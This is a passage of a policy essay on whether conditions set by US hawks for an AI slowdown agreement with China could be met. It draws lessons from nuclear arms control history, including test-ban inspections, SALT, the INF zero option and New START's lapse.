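Sinha used the model to argue that cutting China's chip supply would not stop China from racing while the United States paused. A hawk could reply that the cut would leave China with little chance of winning. A follower that races against a pausing leader wins 18 per cent of the time with the larger lead in the example, but only 3 per cent of the time if the gap grows to 0.5. A leader that far ahead could slow down without needing any concessions from China.

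ChinaTalk thinks the United States could already do this to some extent. It estimates that the American lead would be 13 to 14 months without copying, drawing on IFP's finding that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.

Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months if they all count equally. On that assumption, American labs could give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead. Chinese labs would also have fewer new American models to copy. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to take away a chunk of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for longer might not reduce the lead at all.

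mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer, asks whether slowing American labs could slow the whole world without a treaty. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models. Such a figure would help officials decide how long they could afford to slow down.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Even a lab that instantly understood a rival's innovation would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the lab with more computing power would keep improving in that time. But Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, and they would presumably continue that research if American labs slowed down.

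The case for a unilateral American slowdown also changes as American companies get better at preventing distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. If copying stopped completely, the American lead should grow, but an American slowdown would do less to slow Chinese labs because they would already be unable to copy American models.

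A hawk who accepts ChinaTalk's estimates doesn't need to wait for Beijing before supporting a short slowdown. The United States could use that time to work on safety and prepare the inspections that a longer agreement would need. If it slowed down alone for long, it would use up its lead and have less to bargain with each month.

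## Were earlier hawks' conditions for arms control ever met?

Some conditions were met, though not always in a form that satisfied the people who had set them. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted President Ronald Reagan's "zero option" for intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which many American officials had expected it to refuse. In 1963 negotiators reached a nuclear test ban only by leaving out the tests they could not agree how to inspect. Senator Henry Jackson demanded equal limits in 1972 and then rejected the treaty that contained them. The American demand that China join nuclear arms control has so far produced only a promise of talks. These four cases were picked for their differences, so they can show what may happen to a demanding condition but not how often it happens.

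### How many inspections would be enough?

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in October 1958. That summer, Western and Soviet scientists had agreed that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Underground tests were harder to identify because a small explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. American negotiators therefore insisted that inspectors visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

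American officials disagreed about how much inspection they needed. Christian Herter, who became secretary of state in 1959, would accept an "imperfect" system if it made cheating risky enough to deter violations. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. In June 1959, when officials discussed a quota of 100 inspections a year, John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought even that was not quite enough.

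The two governments then haggled over the number for years. The figures below come from Burr and Montford and from Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

| Date | Inspections a year the US wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not go above three. The numbers were close, though the two governments still disagreed about how the inspections would work.

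The American demand for inspections rested partly on a mistake. Data from underground tests in 1958 seemed to show that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than scientists had thought, which meant more inspections would be needed. But Air Force analysts had overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet delegates rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that no one found the error for several years. If a classified estimate overstated how many chips China was hiding, the US could likewise demand more AI inspections than it needed.

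American motives were mixed. Many officials sincerely believed that instruments alone could not determine what had caused a tremor. President Dwight Eisenhower also wanted foreign observers inside the closed Soviet society. In January 1959 his advisers discussed the propaganda value of the talks while doubting that Moscow would ever accept a real agreement. Khrushchev complained that the inspectors would be spies, and in his memoirs he said he had also refused them because they would have found his country "in a relatively weak position".

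In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States needed an energetic test programme to achieve or keep superiority in nuclear weapons. They also worried about Soviet cheating, but verification alone could not have satisfied them, because even a perfectly verified ban would have stopped the American tests they wanted. An AI hawk who asks for both verification and an American lead may likewise object to limits that can be fully verified.

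The two governments reached a deal by narrowing the treaty. ADST (2016), an oral-history archive of American diplomats, says that Western governments feared any agreement without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent. But Washington had also proposed a ban limited to the air, space and the sea, where countries could detect tests without entering each other's territory. Khrushchev rejected it until 1963. Because the treaty excluded underground tests, it required no on-site inspections, and the negotiators finished in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Joint Chiefs approved the treaty in return for promises on further testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

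The treaty ended radioactive fallout from American and Soviet tests, but it did little to slow the arms race because both countries tested underground. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and the United States has still not ratified it. By the early 2000s instruments could probably detect any test above one kiloton, much better than the scientists had promised for underground tests in 1958. Opponents, including George W. Bush, still said nobody could verify the ban.

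Governments could make a similar bargain over AI by capping training runs large enough to detect and exempting smaller experiments. This would be worthwhile if large runs posed most of the danger. But it would give developers a reason to shift their research to small experiments, just as weapons designers moved their tests underground.

### Equal by whose count?

Amodei takes the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) as a model for his speed limit. In 1972 the talks produced a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. The interim agreement let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States. American officials considered this acceptable because the United States led in bombers, multiple warheads and technology generally.

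Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the new friendliness towards Moscow, proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to the Soviet limits. The Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35. In Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon argues that Jackson wanted both to strengthen the American negotiating position and to make it easier to criticise whatever treaty resulted.

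Jackson seems to have sincerely objected to American inferiority, but he kept changing how he measured it. On 3 August he asked for the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles as the Soviet Union. Eight days later he wanted equal numbers of launchers, adjusted for throw-weight, the weight a missile can carry to its target. In September he added bombers. He had reasons for each version, since a large missile can carry more warheads than a small one, but a negotiator could satisfy one version and fail another. Jackson also refused to let American technology make up for a shortfall in numbers, according to a news report reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972).

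The government largely adopted his demand. When the SALT II talks began that November, equal numbers of missiles and bombers were one of the main American objectives, according to a history published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). In 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to 2,400 missiles and bombers in total and 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. The SALT II treaty of 1979 also set equal ceilings.

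Jackson still found the SALT II treaty badly deficient. Opponents in a televised debate, *The United States and SALT* (1979), said the treaty only appeared equal and did not meet Jackson's standard. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on it. The invasion makes it impossible to know whether Jackson's objections would have defeated the treaty.

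A demand for a "secure lead" in AI could cause the same dispute. If Congress chose one measure of the lead before the talks began, a senator would find it harder to switch to another afterwards. But a single measure might miss something important, as a count of launchers missed the size of the missiles.

### The offer that Moscow accepted

Richard Perle had worked for Jackson and fought SALT on Capitol Hill. In 1981 he was an assistant secretary of defense and, according to Time, the most influential figure in designing the American position for talks on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had aimed hundreds of these missiles at Western Europe, and NATO planned to deploy 572 American ones in response. Perle championed the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union gave up all of its own missiles. Reagan made the offer public that November.

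Under the offer, the Soviet Union would have given up existing missiles in return for the United States dropping a plan to deploy its own. One diplomat recalls in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) that colleagues saw the offer as an attempt to sabotage the talks. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, called it "not negotiable" and warned that people would suspect the United States of using the talks as cover for an arms build-up. According to an essay on the History News Network, Perle did not mind because he had little desire for an agreement. That is a critic's view of Perle, and Reagan may have meant the offer more seriously than Perle, its main designer, did.

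Moscow refused the zero option at first, and the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, he offered to remove Soviet missiles from Europe but wanted to keep some in Asia. He also wanted Reagan to give up the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. Gorbachev later dropped both demands, and he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. A State Department history, *Milestones*, notes that Reagan's officials were more inclined to consider the Soviet proposal because they had suggested the zero option themselves.

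Gorbachev's government had also made an offer of the same kind. In 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, his spokesman later said that the plan's drafters saw almost no chance that the United States would accept it. They expected it to strengthen their negotiating position and win them propaganda points. An insincere offer can be useful to the other side, because a government that has made one publicly is embarrassed to refuse its own terms.

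Hawks credit American strength for the result. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* says that the Soviets "folded" once the American missiles arrived. A history thesis, *Elusive Equality*, instead stresses Gorbachev's new ideas and personal relationships, and his decision to stop pursuing nuclear equality. The explanations are compatible. The missiles gave Moscow something to bargain for, but Gorbachev's predecessors faced the same missiles for more than a year without giving way. The case offers some encouragement to anyone who expects a larger AI lead to persuade Beijing to accept limits, but the United States had no control over who led the Soviet Union.

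### Inspectors on American soil

In 1987 American negotiators wanted the right to inspect any suspicious site in the Soviet Union at short notice. They dropped the demand once Moscow seemed ready to agree. The usual explanation is that American officials realised Soviet inspectors would get the same access to defence plants and intelligence facilities in the United States. But Perle said in an interview with WGBH that Washington had to accept weaker verification to get the Soviet missiles out of Asia. Both reasons may have contributed.

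The treaty still allowed much more inspection than earlier ones. Each country could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. These inspections could cover only sites named in the agreement. Soviet inspectors also kept a permanent watch at a missile plant in Magna, Utah, and American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. Perle would have preferred stronger checks, but the Reagan administration accepted limited ones that also applied to US sites.

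A total ban made the inspectors' work simpler. Once the two countries had destroyed their missiles, any missile an inspector found was a violation, so inspectors did not need to count them. Halting AI training would have some of the same advantage over limiting its speed. But AI hawks who want to search any building in China would face the same problem American officials faced in 1987.

### After detection, what?

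The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. From at least 2013 the United States complained that Russia was violating the treaty, and it formally withdrew in 2019, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. Russia made accusations of its own. American officials believed they had detected a violation, but they could not make Russia comply.

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, anticipated the problem in a 1961 article called "After Detection—What?". *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) quotes the article at length. Iklé argued that even a very high chance of detection won't deter a government that thinks it can discourage, get round or absorb the reaction to its violation, so anyone designing an agreement should study how a violator might escape punishment as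 well as how it might avoid detection.

Iklé doubted that world opinion would do much, because "memory is so short". He expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on bold ones, and he thought the injured country might hesitate to risk other policies it cared about. That country could also restore the pre-agreement military balance, but he considered this a weak deterrent because a cheat would gain an advantage if it escaped detection and be no worse off than if it had never signed if it got caught. He thought deterrence required the injured country to be visibly ready to go beyond restoring the balance, by spending more on defence and accepting a more intense arms race.

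His argument also applies to AI. If inspectors found a secret Chinese training run during a pause and American labs responded by resuming work, that would only be restoration in Iklé's sense. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on a harsher response, the threat of sabotage. A hawk who names verification as the condition for a deal ought to say what the United States would do if it detected a violation.

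The evidence would also have to persuade other governments. Roberts writes that the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He adds that some governments may find it easier to argue about evidence than to help punish a violation. Evidence of secret AI research might consist of chip records and intercepted messages, which would be easier to dispute than a photograph of a missile.

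### Waiting for China

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. In his first term, Trump tried and failed to bring China into nuclear talks. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that arms control "can no longer be a bilateral issue", according to eNCA's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* (2026). *Back from the Brink?* (Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that if the United States alone showed restraint, Russia and China would be free to build.

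The concern about China has a basis. In testimony published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary of war, told Congress in March that China's stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and would probably pass 1,000 by 2030. But China still has far fewer warheads than Russia or the United States. Kommersant's *Три в уме* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives independent estimates of 4,400 usable warheads for Russia, 3,700 for the United States and 620 for China. Shen Jian, a Chinese ambassador, said it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to join three-way talks, according to Space War. Beijing wanted Russia and the United States to cut first.

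It is harder to judge how seriously Washington pursued the demand. In January Trump had told The New York Times that he would make a deal with Russia without China. The Arms Control Association complained in its *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that the administration had not explained what format the talks would take or what each country would gain. In *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, the group said it saw no sign that Trump's officials had proposed nuclear talks to China since he returned to office. Russia had offered to keep New START's warhead limits for another year if the United States did too. Washington did not respond, according to Russian officials cited in An ninh Thủ đô's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026).

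Trump did raise the subject later in the year. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that he, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Even this was a change from China's refusal in February. But the declaration set no limits, and public accounts of any negotiations on limits since then are hard to find. The demand may have helped persuade China to agree to a dialogue, while the United States and Russia went without the binding limits they had before.

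The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches, which China has already given voluntarily for two submarine missile tests. It also thinks China might accept New START's ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, because China is unlikely to exceed it. An equal ceiling would leave China plenty of room to expand its arsenal, which an American hawk might dislike. Beijing would reject a freeze at present levels because it would keep China permanently behind, and would probably reject an AI freeze for the same reason.

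Demands to include one country can also lead to demands to include others. Russia has repeatedly said that multilateral limits must take account of Britain and France. Both refuse, and like China they cite their much smaller arsenals. An AI agreement could face the same problem if Washington refused to sign anything with Beijing until every country with an advanced lab joined.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

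In all four cases, governments that distrusted each other had to decide how much secrecy and advantage to give up. American and Chinese officials would face the same choice over AI. Missiles, though, are military objects that inspectors and satellites can count. Inspectors can count AI chips too, but the same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next.

Companies build AI mostly for civilian use, which makes limits harder to agree on and enforce. Roberts wrote in 2001 that inspections had become harder as treaties reached into commercial activity, because forbidden work might happen in private facilities and a country's civilian industry might help it break out of a treaty quickly. He found the line between permitted and forbidden work especially unclear in biology, and AI is more like biology than missiles in this respect. Civilians would also lose more in peacetime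 from a limit on AI. Nobody outside the armed forces had a use for a Soviet SS-20 missile, but a pause on AI would reduce companies' revenue and might delay new medicines.

The largest difference between nuclear arms control and limits on AI may be how quickly the United States would have to respond to a violation. It could spend six years objecting to Russian missiles because it could still deter an attack with its thousands of nuclear weapons. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months in superintelligence could be decisive, an equally slow response to a secret AI project would come far too late.
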